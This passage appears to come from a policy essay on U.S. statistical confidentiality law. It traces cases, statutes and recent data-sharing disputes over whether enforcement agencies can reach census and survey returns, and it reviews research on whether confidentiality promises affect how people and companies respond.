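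The Commerce Department and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also pointed out that companies keep their accounts in different ways, so many had to regroup their figures and fill gaps with estimates to fit the Census Bureau's categories. Junior staff often sent in preliminary numbers without consulting the company's lawyers. A rough figure may do little harm in a national total, but it could mislead a court about one company. The Chamber doubted that a company would risk giving the FTC such estimates, which weakened Clark's point that the FTC could demand the same information directly.

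The FTC replied that in three years it had sent well over 100 requests that let companies supply either the information or photocopies of their census reports. On a quick check, it found that no company had objected to giving copies, and several companies without copies had obtained them from the Census Bureau. This is useful evidence that many companies did not consider their census returns dangerous, but weak evidence of how they would react to compulsion, because they could choose what to send. The FTC acknowledged that it had not offered St. Regis that choice.

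The FTC also suggested a simpler solution, in which the Bureau would stop telling companies to keep copies of their reports and instead lend them their old reports whenever they needed to fill in new ones. Because the loaned copies would remain the Bureau's property, the FTC believed they could not be subpoenaed from the companies. This might have worked, but officials would have had to lend out a report each time they wanted to discuss an answer with a company.

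### The 1962 amendment

Congress sided with the statisticians, and President Kennedy signed the amendment on 15 October 1962. It gave file copies the immunity that section 9 of Title 13 still provides. The subcommittee chairman's bill would have protected copies of "information, reports, and other data", but the administration persuaded Congress to narrow the wording to copies of "census reports". The FTC had feared that a company could use the broader phrase to withhold its ordinary production figures, and the Justice Department had opposed any bill that protected the underlying records.

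Walter Ryan of the Budget Bureau told the subcommittee he thought the protection was narrow, covering only what a company wrote on the census form itself. An attached sheet would not be protected, even if the form said "see attached sheet," and neither would a letter explaining an answer.

Congressman Morris Udall asked about another gap. Courts sometimes made people request copies of their own tax returns from the government and hand them to an opponent in a lawsuit. He thought a court could make a company do the same with its census report, even if the company had destroyed its file copy. The amendment protects copies that a company has "retained", which may not include one it obtains later under a court order. Section 8 bans the use of transcripts supplied by the government to a respondent's detriment, which probably closes most of this gap.

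The amendment also covered only the Census Bureau. Ewan Clague, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, testified that all his surveys were voluntary and that some employers were already citing the *St. Regis* decision when they hesitated to answer. His respondents also kept carbon copies, which he hoped judges would protect by analogy with the census. Ryan said the Budget Bureau had considered a more general law, perhaps an amendment to the Federal Reports Act, but had chosen to fix the census law first because that was urgent. Congress did not pass a general law until CIPSEA, forty years later.

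### Shell Oil and the form that antitrust officials helped design

The next conflict involved a statistical agency that had not promised a firewall. Congress created the EIA in 1977, after the energy crisis, and gave it unusual independence. *The U.S. Energy Information Administration*, by Lawson, Holt and Ratner, explains that the EIA's administrator does not need approval from anyone else in the Energy Department to collect or analyze data. Congress also told the EIA to create a financial report for major energy companies, detailed enough to analyze competition in the industry.

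The EIA sent the report, Form EIA-28, to 27 companies in October 1978. It notified them that it would give identifiable answers to the Justice Department, the FTC, the Interior Secretary or the Comptroller General if they stated in writing that they needed the data for their duties. The company would get ten days' warning. Eight of the companies, including Shell, Texaco, Gulf and Mobil, sued. They argued that the Justice Department and the FTC had turned an energy survey into a tool for antitrust enforcement.

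The record partly supported them. *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, recounts that EIA staff had invited suggestions from other agencies since the spring of 1977. Justice Department and FTC officials took an active part, partly to get information for antitrust work. The EIA adopted many of their suggestions but seems to have rejected more than half outright. For example, it refused to make oil companies divide their profits between refining and marketing, and it asked for less geographical detail on coal reserves than the antitrust officials wanted.

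Judge Walter Stapleton ruled for the government. The companies could not identify any question that had no value for energy policy. He thought this was because the two purposes overlapped. Congress had told energy officials to promote competition, so "antitrust information concerning the energy industry is energy planning data", he wrote. The argument is persuasive for this form, because Congress had expressly asked for an analysis of competition. But it would also justify almost any question an enforcement agency wanted to add to an energy survey, so companies would have little protection against a form designed with investigators in mind.

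The companies' doubts about the form had some support from the GAO, the congressional audit office. It had complained that the EIA had not adequately defined what data it needed or planned how to use them, and it worried that the form might collect too much, too little or the wrong kind of data (GAO 1978). That criticism is at least as consistent with an overambitious survey as with a disguised investigation.

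The companies also argued that the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority, barred the EIA from sharing their answers. Stapleton assumed that the Act covered transfers between agencies but found the necessary authority in section 12(f) of the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which provided for giving such information to other federal agencies "for official use upon request". He reasoned that Congress wanted to protect the data's commercial value, which would survive as long as the receiving agency kept the data from the public. In effect, he found that Congress had protected energy companies' data from publication but not from use by enforcement agencies. The Federal Reports Act did not help the companies either, because the EIA had not declared their answers confidential when it collected them.

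The companies also alleged that the EIA's first administrator, Lincoln Moses, had favored keeping some data confidential until Energy Secretary James Schlesinger ordered him to share them. Judge Stapleton found no evidence that Schlesinger had taken part in the decision on this form. He wrote that even if Schlesinger had, the law guaranteed the administrator's independence in collecting and analyzing data, not in deciding who could see them.

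In 1980 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the judgment in *Shell Oil Company v. the Department of Energy*, essentially for Stapleton's reasons. The companies then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and it declined in March 1981.

Justice Lewis Powell dissented from that refusal in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981). He noted that the EIA was compelling the 27 companies to answer 7,200 requests covering virtually all aspects of their finances. Antitrust prosecutors could then obtain information that the law might have stopped them from demanding directly. He thought the EIA's power should not become "a blanket discovery authority" for the Justice Department and the FTC, and he wanted the Court to decide whether Congress had intended that.

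Stapleton had answered part of this concern by leaving the companies free to object if an enforcement agency ever used the data against them. That remedy comes too late to stop investigators from reading the figures and learning which documents to ask for next. Even if a judge excludes the form from evidence, the investigators still know what it says. Still, the EIA had broken no promise. Unlike the oil companies that reported to the Bureau of Mines, these companies had known before they answered who might read the form.

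### The 1991 opinion and CIPSEA

Heating oil prices jumped in December 1989, and oil prices rose again during the Persian Gulf crisis. The Justice Department opened investigations into possible price-fixing and asked the EIA for data on individual companies. The EIA refused, arguing that a statistical agency's data should not be used for law enforcement. The department closed its investigation without the data but later reopened the matter.

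The U.S. Department of Justice no longer needed the argument about subpoenas because, as it had noted in an earlier opinion on export data, the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 had replaced the Federal Reports Act. It relied instead on the Federal Energy Administration Act, the law under which Shell had lost. On 20 March 1991 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this act required the EIA to give company-specific data to the Justice Department, or to any other federal agency that requested them for official use. The EIA told its respondents that official use "may include enforcement of Federal law".

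The opinion went further than the result in *Shell Oil*, where the question was whether the EIA was allowed to share data it had already decided to share. Under the opinion, the EIA had to share data even when it objected. The Justice Department was interpreting the law in its own favor, but its reading had reasonable support in the text, because section 12(f) provides that such information "shall be disclosed" on request. Similarly, under another energy law from 1974 (15 USC 796), a company's proprietary energy data did not count as confidential when the Attorney General or the FTC needed them for their duties.

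After the 1991 opinion, "confidential" on an EIA form could mean only that the public would not see the answers. In 2001 the EIA proposed to treat more data on individual power plants as confidential, to protect companies in the newly competitive electricity markets. FTC staff objected that state and federal regulators used such data to simulate the power grid and judge proposed mergers (FTC 2001). The staff suggested giving agencies selective access if the EIA went ahead. Federal agencies could already request the data under the 1991 opinion, so the proposal threatened state regulators' access more than the FTC's.

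CIPSEA overrode the opinion in 2002 for data that the EIA collects under a statistical pledge, but the change was slow to reach respondents. Anderson and Seltzer found that the EIA still listed the 1991 position as policy on its website until 2005, and the Office of Management and Budget did not issue its guidance on CIPSEA until 2007. They consider CIPSEA's wording clearer than section 4(b) but doubt that statisticians could withstand a sustained challenge from a powerful Attorney General.

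### Wording, rank and copies

Ankeny lost because section 4(b) was ambiguous and because his superiors could hand over his data. Today's law is much clearer, and the Trust Regulation would let only the head of a recognized statistical unit decide whether to release data. But Ankeny's promise might still not qualify for CIPSEA's protection, because he had reserved the right to show companies' answers to defense agencies. CIPSEA covers data collected exclusively for statistics, and an agency that allows even one other official use doesn't meet that condition.

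Outside the census, the copies that companies keep of their statistical returns are still unprotected, as St. Regis's were, because CIPSEA doesn't cover them. The EIA could reduce the risk to companies by not asking them to keep copies, as the FTC once suggested, although many would probably keep them anyway for their own records.

In the Shell case and the 1991 dispute, energy law favored the investigators, and CIPSEA reverses that only where the EIA has pledged confidentiality. An enforcement agency that wants companies' answers therefore has its best chance before the survey begins, when it can still persuade the EIA not to make that pledge.

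## Lawful ways around the guarantee

Even if a statistical agency strictly keeps its confidentiality pledge, enforcement officials can learn a good deal about its respondents. They can ask the agency for a table, persuade Congress to change the law, or get the same facts from another agency's files. Political leaders can also pressure the statisticians.

### Tables made to order

In August 2002 the Census Bureau made a table for a law-enforcement agency that soon became part of the Department of Homeland Security. The table listed cities of at least 10,000 people where 1,000 or more had reported Arab ancestry in the 2000 census. In December 2003 the Bureau sent the department another table, more than a thousand pages long, that counted people of Arab ancestry by ZIP code and divided them into groups such as Egyptian, Iraqi and Palestinian.

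The public learned of the tables in July 2004, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, obtained them through a public-records request. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* reports no sign that Homeland Security had asked for similar figures on any other ethnic group.

Kincannon, then the Bureau's director, said a junior Homeland Security employee had been unable to get the figures from the Bureau's public website and had asked a junior census employee for help (El-Badry and Swanson 2007, *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*). The e-mails that EPIC obtained fit his explanation. In April 2004, the analyst who had sent the ZIP code file four months earlier told a customs official that "my superiors are now asking questions about the usage of that data".

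The customs official replied that he wanted to choose languages for airport signs telling travelers to report the currency they carried. El-Badry and Swanson asked why he would need ZIP codes or figures for cities without airports, and pointed out that 98% of Arab Americans spoke English fluently. Those objections are fair, but it is also easy to believe that he made a clumsy request because he couldn't use the website.

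The Bureau broke no law. Hermann Habermann, then its deputy director, said that it was "required to provide information to other federal agencies". That probably overstates the duty, since section 8(b) of Title 13 permits the Bureau to make tables on request but does not require it to. Kincannon's better defense was that anyone could have found the same data on the website. The Army could not have found the block counts it received in 1942 anywhere else, whereas a refusal in 2003 would mainly have delayed the customs official.

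The Bureau then tightened its rules. Until 2004 it reviewed requests for special tables only when the customer was paying, which exempted most government agencies. Under the new procedure, an associate director must approve any special table that a law-enforcement or intelligence agency requests about a "sensitive population", according to American City & County's *Census Bureau Adopts Policy On Sensitive Data Release*. The announced rule therefore allows these tables with approval, although El-Badry and Swanson describe the change as a refusal to help such agencies with them at all. In March 2005 the Bureau also appointed a privacy officer.

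The Census Bureau's *Policy and Sensitivity Review Checklist for Division and Office Chiefs*, last revised in 2021, also mentions a policy that staff should encourage law-enforcement agencies to make their own tables from public data and warn them that the public can obtain any table the Bureau supplies. The warning is a sensible deterrent, since an official with a weak reason for wanting a table may not want the request reported in the press.

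These rules would protect companies less. The Bureau's definition of sensitive populations includes children, noncitizens, prisoners, poor people and small minority groups, but not businesses. If a regulator ordered a table about data centers, the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board would have to approve it. According to the Census Bureau's *Protecting Confidentiality*, the board reviews every special table to protect the data of individuals and business establishments. But the board's job is to prevent identification, and the 2004 rule would not clearly require a senior official to ask why the regulator wanted the table.

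### The ban on noise infusion

In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26) banned noise infusion, which means adding random values to some entries in a dataset. The board can therefore no longer use this method to protect respondents. The ban covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis disseminate, apparently including tables made to order from confidential returns.

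The order's preferred method is coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. The agencies may suppress a figure (leave it blank) only as a last resort, when the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would ruin the product.

Suppose a county has two paper mills, one with 40 employees and the other with 60. If the Bureau publishes the true total of 100, the smaller mill can subtract its own 40 and learn its rival's size. If the Bureau adds noise and publishes 107, the smaller mill gets 67 and can't tell how far off that is. Under the order, the Bureau could instead publish a range of 50 to 149, which shows the smaller mill only that its rival has between 10 and 109 employees. It could also merge the county with its neighbor or leave the figure blank. These methods can protect the mills at least as well as noise does, but everyone else learns less about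 the county.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* defends the order by saying that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. It calls the change a "positive shift" but concedes that the remaining methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups. George Cook, the acting director, told a statisticians' conference on 2 August 2026 that the Bureau had not changed its interpretation of Title 13. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart 2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders also said they were not discontinuing any data products. Two days later the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year figures from the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey.

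Critics object to both the substance of the order and the way the department issued it. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) predicts that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical experts. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) cites leaked plans for the 2030 census that present the order as a reason to stop asking about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

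The department has offered little public support for the order. Its spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics. She did not respond when NPR asked for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. But there is a real argument for the order, because users of the 2020 redistricting data had complained that noise might make the figures unusable.

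The order does not let an investigator read anyone's return. If the Bureau responds by publishing less, investigators will learn less from its tables. But Beth Jarosz, of the data users' association, told NPR that privacy could be at risk if the Bureau kept publishing the same amount of data without noise. A table that identified a respondent would violate section 9 of Title 13, and the order gives way to any statute it conflicts with. Investigators could still read the table before anyone enforced the statute.

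The order will affect companies unevenly. Most of the Bureau's economic indicators will hardly change, because the Bureau already protects them by suppression. But it has long used noise in County Business Patterns, its local statistics on businesses, and is still looking for an alternative. Local figures like these are the most likely to expose a large data center in a small county. The order does not apply to the EIA, which is in a different department.

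### A later statute

Congress can give investigators access to individual returns, as it did for education statistics in 2001. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the Education Department's statistical agency, surveys students, families and schools. A 1994 law allowed it to use identifiable answers only for statistics and made those answers immune from legal process. Section 508 of the Patriot Act, signed 45 days after the September 11 attacks, opened them to terrorism investigations.

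Seltzer and Anderson's *NCES and the Patriot Act* reconstructs how this happened. By 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks, the government's statistical policy office was already trying to block or limit the idea. The Justice Department included it in a draft bill on 20 September. The first House bill left it out, but Senate leaders put it back on 11 October, and the House accepted the Senate's text the next day. The White House budget office's official statements on the two bills did not mention statistical confidentiality. President George W. Bush signed the act on 26 October.

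A year later Congress moved the provision into the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002, and it remains in the U.S. Code. The Attorney General, or a Justice Department official ranked assistant attorney general or higher, can apply to a court for an order without the other side being heard. The applicant must certify that specific facts give reason to believe the data are relevant to a terrorism investigation or prosecution. If the application includes that certification, the court "shall issue" the order, even if the judge does not find the facts convincing. Investigators may then keep the data, pass them on and use them as evidence at trial. The provision covers all the data the agency holds, including answers that people gave before 2001 under the old promise.

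NCES's *Confidentiality Laws* assures respondents that their data are protected "in all instances", because the Attorney General must follow guidelines to keep them confidential. Those guidelines keep the data secret, but respondents had also been promised a firewall between statistics and enforcement. Route Fifty's *Education statistics agency plays loose with privacy* (2002), a column by Robert Gellman, argued that a record cannot be both statistical and administrative, and that allowing any administrative use destroys its statistical character. This overstates the law's effect, since the exception covers only terrorism, and an official looking into a family's student aid still can't use its survey answers. But the column's criticism of the pledge is fair, because NCES could no longer promise to use answers only for statistics.

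NCES was also slow to tell respondents. Seltzer and Anderson began questioning it about the change in November 2001. In March 2002 they found NCES surveys still going through government clearance with outdated assurances, and NCES first mentioned section 508 on its website that April. The National Center for Health Statistics was more careful, insisting that a survey it ran jointly with NCES warn people in January 2002 that investigators might use their answers. NCES said it had received no requests for data under section 508 as of 25 June 2002, but the law had already changed the promise to every respondent.

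The main safeguard against a later statute is that Congress must pass it openly and, at least for census data, make its intention very clear. In 2010, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Patriot Act's general powers did not reach census returns, citing the fact that Congress had specifically named education data in section 508 of the act. Openness also gives opponents a chance to object, if they have time. The budget office publicly raised concerns about statistical confidentiality in a homeland security bill in June 2002, but had raised none during the rush to pass the Patriot Act in October 2001. A company reporting its AI computing capacity would have to consider how Congress might treat that information in a similar emergency.

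### The same facts from other records

Investigators don't need a new statute if another agency already has the information they want. In 2025 and 2026, immigration officials obtained addresses and other personal details from tax and Medicaid files, which are administrative records. People had supplied the information to pay their taxes or get public health coverage, and no agency had promised to use it only for statistics.

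After Watergate, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayer information with other agencies except under strict conditions. In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code. The IRS had shared 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the policy (Raymond 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

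Two appeals rulings from 2026 are consistent because they answer different questions about IRS disclosure of addresses to ICE. In February the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the tax code allows the IRS to disclose an address if it receives a valid request. On 8 September the same court upheld the block on the IRS's actual procedure because the requests had not met the legal conditions. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without checking any individually. Under the court's reading of the law, ICE may therefore still get addresses, but the IRS has to check each request properly.

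A federal judge in Massachusetts also temporarily blocked the sharing in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that on 7 October judges of the First Circuit, which hears appeals from Massachusetts, questioned the government's reading of the tax code. They suggested that this reading could expose nearly anyone's tax return.

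The Medicaid dispute began in July 2025, when California and other states sued to stop health officials from sharing enrollees' data with ICE. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the sharing that August. In December, his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) let ICE receive the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. It still barred the sharing of health records and of data on citizens and lawful permanent residents.

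The states soon accused the government of flouting the order. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reports that on 30 April 2026 the government agreed to stop using 22 states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement until the judge clarified the order's limits. In July, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) described court filings showing that Medicaid officials had improperly shared data on millions of people with ICE. ICE had then passed the data to Palantir, a data-analysis company. On 3 September the judge ruled that ICE could not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to agree on a way to protect others who were in the country lawfully but temporarily.

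The December order gives immigration officials only weak support for a claim to census answers. One of the laws behind it requires federal agencies to give those officials, on request, "any information in any records" about the identity and location of noncitizens. Read alone, those words would cover the Census Bureau's files. But the judge also relied on the Medicaid confidentiality law, which allows disclosure where another federal law provides for it. Section 9 of Title 13 has no such general exception, and government lawyers have long presumed that broad information-sharing laws do not override it.

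Courts enforced the safeguards on these records, but only after the IRS had given ICE much of the data. Pillard warned IRS staff that they face civil and criminal penalties for willful unlawful disclosures (quoted in CPA Practice Advisor, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The warning may discourage further sharing, but it can't undo the disclosures already made.

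Companies leave similar records in permit files and utility bills, and for surveys other than the census, a regulator could subpoena a company's own copy of its response. The value of a firewall to a company therefore depends on how much the survey asks for that other agencies don't already have.

### Pressure on the agency

The noise order is also the clearest recent example of a department overruling its statisticians, who under the Trust Regulation are supposed to choose their own methods. Census Bureau leaders argued at the August conference that how to balance accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy question. At least three audience members replied that ranking accuracy first may be policy, but choosing a method is technical work. They had the better argument, because the order bans a method instead of setting an accuracy standard and letting the statisticians decide how to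 meet it.

The order also requires the Bureau's director to work with the Office of the General Counsel on a legal evaluation of each product before release. This involves lawyers in every release, though it doesn't give them the power to veto publication. The Trust Regulation, by contrast, says statistical units should publish without outside clearance.

Political leaders can also change who runs an agency. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. The dismissal concerned published totals, and nobody had asked her for access to an employer's return. But the Trust Regulation relies on the head of each statistical unit to refuse improper access. A president who can replace that person can look for someone more willing to grant it, much as Roosevelt's administration replaced Austin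 with Capt in 1941.

Staff cuts have a less direct effect. NPR reported that the administration's cuts to the federal workforce had reduced the Census Bureau's expertise shortly before the noise order. The Bureau now has to design new protections for many of its products with fewer experienced people, which makes delays and mistakes more likely. Access to an agency's computers would be a more direct threat, because an outsider with the right permissions could copy returns without asking the director. The access logs that the Trust Regulation requires would record such an intrusion but not prevent it.

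After the Arab American tables, El-Badry and Swanson proposed a larger remedy: moving the Census Bureau out of the executive branch and putting it under a permanent, nonpolitical panel, similar to the Federal Reserve Board or the Congressional Budget Office. They noted that White House pressure need not be illegal or sinister. The Nixon White House, for example, forced a last-minute question about Hispanic ethnicity onto the 1970 census. An independent panel would make it harder for a department to dictate methods or for a president to install a compliant director, but it would not stop Congress from passing another law like section 508.

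None of these events of 2025 and 2026 is a confirmed release of Title 13 or CIPSEA records to an enforcement agency. The records ICE obtained came from tax and Medicaid files, and the known pressure on statisticians concerned what they publish. But the lack of a confirmed release is poor evidence that none has happened. The courts in the tax and Medicaid cases were not examining statistical agencies, and inspectors general may not yet have carried out their first reviews under the Trust Regulation. A release can also stay secret for decades, as the 1943 release of names to the Treasury did until 2007.

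## Whether the promise changes what people and companies report

Statistical officials have argued for more than a century that companies answer more fully and truthfully if investigators cannot read their returns. Researchers have tested this claim mostly on households, and have mostly measured whether people answer, not whether they tell the truth.

### When a false return pays

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much the promise has to achieve. Suppose a company has something to hide and would lose an amount F if an enforcement agency read its true return. Let q be the chance that the return reaches the agency, d the chance that statisticians catch a false return, and S the penalty for filing one. The company gains by filing a false return when

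q × F > d × S

A firewall discourages lying by making q smaller.

Suppose F is $50 million. Title 13 caps S at $10,000 for a company's willfully false answer, and FindLaw's *13 U.S.C. § 224* still lists that figure. Even if the Census Bureau were certain to catch the lie (d = 1), lying would pay once q passed one in 5,000 ($10,000 divided by $50 million). If the Bureau caught only one false return in ten, the threshold would fall to one in 50,000. A lawyer who knew what happened in 1942 would hesitate to put q that low.

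Other assumptions give higher, less alarming thresholds. Prosecutors might charge a deliberate lie under the general federal law against false statements, and if that raised S to $500,000, the threshold would be 1%. F should also include only the loss that the return itself would cause. If investigators could prove most of their case from electricity bills, F might be $500,000 instead of $50 million, and with the $10,000 fine the threshold would be 2%.

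Refusing to answer is often cheaper than lying. A company that refuses can be fined at most $500, so a false return has a lower expected fine only if d is below 5%. A company with a secret might therefore do better to leave the form blank, unless it thought refusing would attract attention.

The model leaves out much of what keeps companies from lying. A company caught lying to the government may lose the trust of lenders and customers, and an auditor may notice that the return doesn't match the accounts. The employee who fills in the form usually has nothing to gain from falsifying it. These restraints probably matter more than the fine, since if fines were the only restraint, almost any company with a $50 million secret would have reason to lie.

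### Experiments with the wording of the promise

The Census Bureau ran an early experiment for a National Research Council panel, which reported in 1979. Interviewers promised some households permanent confidentiality and told others that government agencies and the public might see their answers. The promise reduced refusals, but very few households refused in either group. The refusal rate was 1.8% with the promise and 2.8% with the warning.

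*Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) combined the results of the published experiments. It found no support for the idea that stronger assurances generally improve response, but assurances did help slightly when the questions were sensitive. This fits the model, in which a promise matters only to respondents with something to lose.

Later experiments found even smaller effects. Dillman, Singer and Clark (1996) sent census questionnaires to a national sample of 30,000 households and found no significant difference in response rates between two prominently displayed confidentiality statements. Telling people that the law required them to answer did raise the completion rate, even when the message appeared only on the envelope. Buskirk, Kirchner and colleagues (2018), in *The Fine Print*, tested a longer privacy statement on a mail survey and found no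 effect on response.

Ruggles and Magnuson (2023), in *It's None of Their Damn Business*, find little evidence for the Census Bureau's belief in strong confidentiality guarantees. They cite experiments in which assurances made people more worried and less likely to respond. In their view, Americans have mainly objected to the government's questions, not to the risk that it would disclose their answers. They also note that the net census undercount fell from 5.3% in 1930 to 0.1% in 2000, with one interruption in 1990, despite several waves of public anxiety about privacy.

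The undercount is a poor measure of people's willingness to cooperate, because the Census Bureau sends interviewers to households that don't return the form. The experiments are better evidence, but most of them changed only what the form said. Title 13 protects every household that answers the census, whichever statement it receives. These experiments therefore show that rewording a promise has little effect, but not how people would answer if Congress repealed the protection and investigators began using the returns.

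### Privacy worries and census response

Other researchers have asked people how much they worry about privacy and then checked whether they returned their census forms. Mayer (2002) reviewed this work for the Bureau in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*. In one study, concern about privacy and confidentiality explained about 3% of the variation in mail response to the 1990 census. A study of the 2000 census also found that worried people were less likely to return the form.

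People who distrust the government may both doubt its promises and ignore its mail, so worry about confidentiality may not be what kept them from answering. Several of the studies that Mayer reviewed found that general attitudes toward government and civic duty mattered more than beliefs about confidentiality.

Experiments with sensitive questions avoid this problem. When the Bureau asked for the Social Security number of even one household member, mail response fell by 2.1% in areas that the census usually covers well and by 2.7% in areas that it covers badly. *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* (Brown, Heggeness and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier trial in which the drop was 3.4 percentage points. The questions on a form thus seem to affect response more than its reassurances do.

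There is much less evidence about accuracy. Mayer found little quantitative research on whether worried people give worse answers. In focus groups in the 1970s and 1980s, some participants said they had lied or left questions blank when they thought the census was too personal, but the focus groups don't show how common this is.

Small average effects also don't rule out an occasional crisis. In a survey a week before Britain's 1971 census, only 47% of people believed their answers would be kept confidential. Some people burned their forms in public.

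### The citizenship question

In March 2018 the Commerce Department announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a citizen. Title 13 would have barred immigration officials from using the answers, but Brown and colleagues at the Census Bureau still predicted that the question would reduce self-response by 8.8 percentage points in households that might include a noncitizen, and by about 2.5 points overall. They based this prediction on addresses that had received both the 2010 census, which did not ask about citizenship, and the American Community Survey, which did.

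One weakness of the prediction was that the American Community Survey is much longer than the census and may put people off for other reasons. Researchers outside the Bureau had predicted larger effects by asking people what they would do. One survey of Mexican immigrants suggested that undocumented people would be 55 percentage points less likely to take part, but what people say they will do doesn't reliably predict what they do.

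In the summer of 2019 the Census Bureau tested the citizenship question on a random national sample of 480,000 homes, half of which received a form that included it. The *2019 Census Test Report* gives a response rate of 51.5% with the question and 52.0% without it. The difference was a fifth of the predicted drop and was not statistically significant.

*Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response* (Brown and Heggeness, 2024) explains much of the conflict. The Bureau's first analysis had grouped homes by the makeup of their neighborhoods. Brown and Heggeness instead used tax, Social Security and other administrative records to find out who lived at each address, including addresses that never replied. The biggest drop was in households where someone had an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the tax authorities issue to noncitizens who can't get a Social Security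 number. Their response rate was 27.5% without the question and about three percentage points (11%) lower with it. Because these households made up only 2.4% of the sample, the drop lowered the national rate by less than a tenth of a point.

Some people responded but held back information. The question raised the share of online respondents who quit partway through by 54%, though from a low base. The gap between the number of people respondents said lived in their home and the number they then described also grew by 36%. The headline response rate doesn't capture all of this harm, because a household that leaves out a relative still counts as having responded.

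The timing of the test may also have affected the results. It began on 13 June 2019, and two weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against the government's decision to add the question. The department dropped the question on 2 July, while people were still returning their forms. Census officials acknowledged that public opinion might have influenced the responses, according to NPR's *Census Bureau finds Latinos, Asians sensitive to now-blocked citizenship question* (2019). The news may have reassured some people. The controversy may have frightened others into ignoring both versions of the form, which would have hidden some of the question's effect.

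The 2019 test is still the best evidence on how sensitive questions affect response, but both halves of the sample had the same legal protection, so it measured only how people react to a risky question when a firewall is in place. Some of those with the most to fear chose not to rely on the firewall.

The Census Bureau was asking about citizenship again in its 2026 test, according to Georgetown CCF's *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*. The results will be hard to compare with those from 2019 because the Bureau had cut the test from six sites to two and switched to the longer American Community Survey form.

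### Evidence from companies

The most direct testimony that companies had withheld returns is a June 1961 letter from census director Richard Scammon to the Antitrust Division, which Anderson and Seltzer quote. Scammon wrote that the Bureau was "lacking reports from some of our largest companies" in a few of its basic statistical series. He also wrote that companies had become more reluctant to supply data voluntarily, and he blamed the court cases over file copies.

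Scammon had an interest in the matter, since he was trying to stop a subpoena. He gave no names or numbers and didn't compare the gaps with those of earlier years. But his claim was modest, and a census director has little reason to invent gaps in his own statistics, especially when writing to an official who could ask for details. The letter is good evidence that some large companies had not sent in reports, but weaker evidence that the court cases were the reason. Scammon didn't mention false returns. The best testimony on those is Goldfield's recollection that FTC staff trusted census forms because companies had filled them in under a guarantee.

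Surveys of businesses suggest that many don't believe in the firewall. In *Confidentiality Perceptions and Response*, Greenia, Jensen and Lane analyzed a survey sent to 5,000 American businesses, of which 509 replied. About 29% were very or extremely concerned about giving data to statistical agencies, compared with 38% for regulators. Among companies with at least 500 employees, the figures were 28% and 32%, so large companies were nearly as worried about statistical agencies as about regulators.

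In the same survey, 62% of businesses agreed that statistical agencies keep company data confidential, but 70% agreed that any federal agency could get the data whenever it wanted. Many must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent if they took "confidential" to mean hidden from the public but not from the government. Businesses that believed the agencies keep data confidential were about 20 percentage points less likely to be seriously worried about giving them data. But only a tenth of the businesses replied, and those that most dislike government surveys may have been less likely to do so. The survey also asked about attitudes and did not check what the businesses reported to the agencies.

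The employees who fill in the forms often give confidentiality little thought. Nichols and Willimack, both of the Census Bureau, describe interviews with staff at 30 large companies in 1998 and 1999. Staff complained much more about answering the same questions for several agencies than about who might read the answers. Many had never considered whether confidentiality rules differed between agencies. Staff generally liked statistical agencies sharing data if it meant fewer forms, but they did not want the tax authorities to have access and had mixed feelings about access for the FTC.

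They were also more concerned about detailed figures. Sales at individual stores or profit margins could reveal a company's strategy, while company-wide totals were often already in annual reports. Some companies held back their figures from the Bureau until management or shareholders had seen them, which suggests that a company can protect itself by reporting late rather than falsely.

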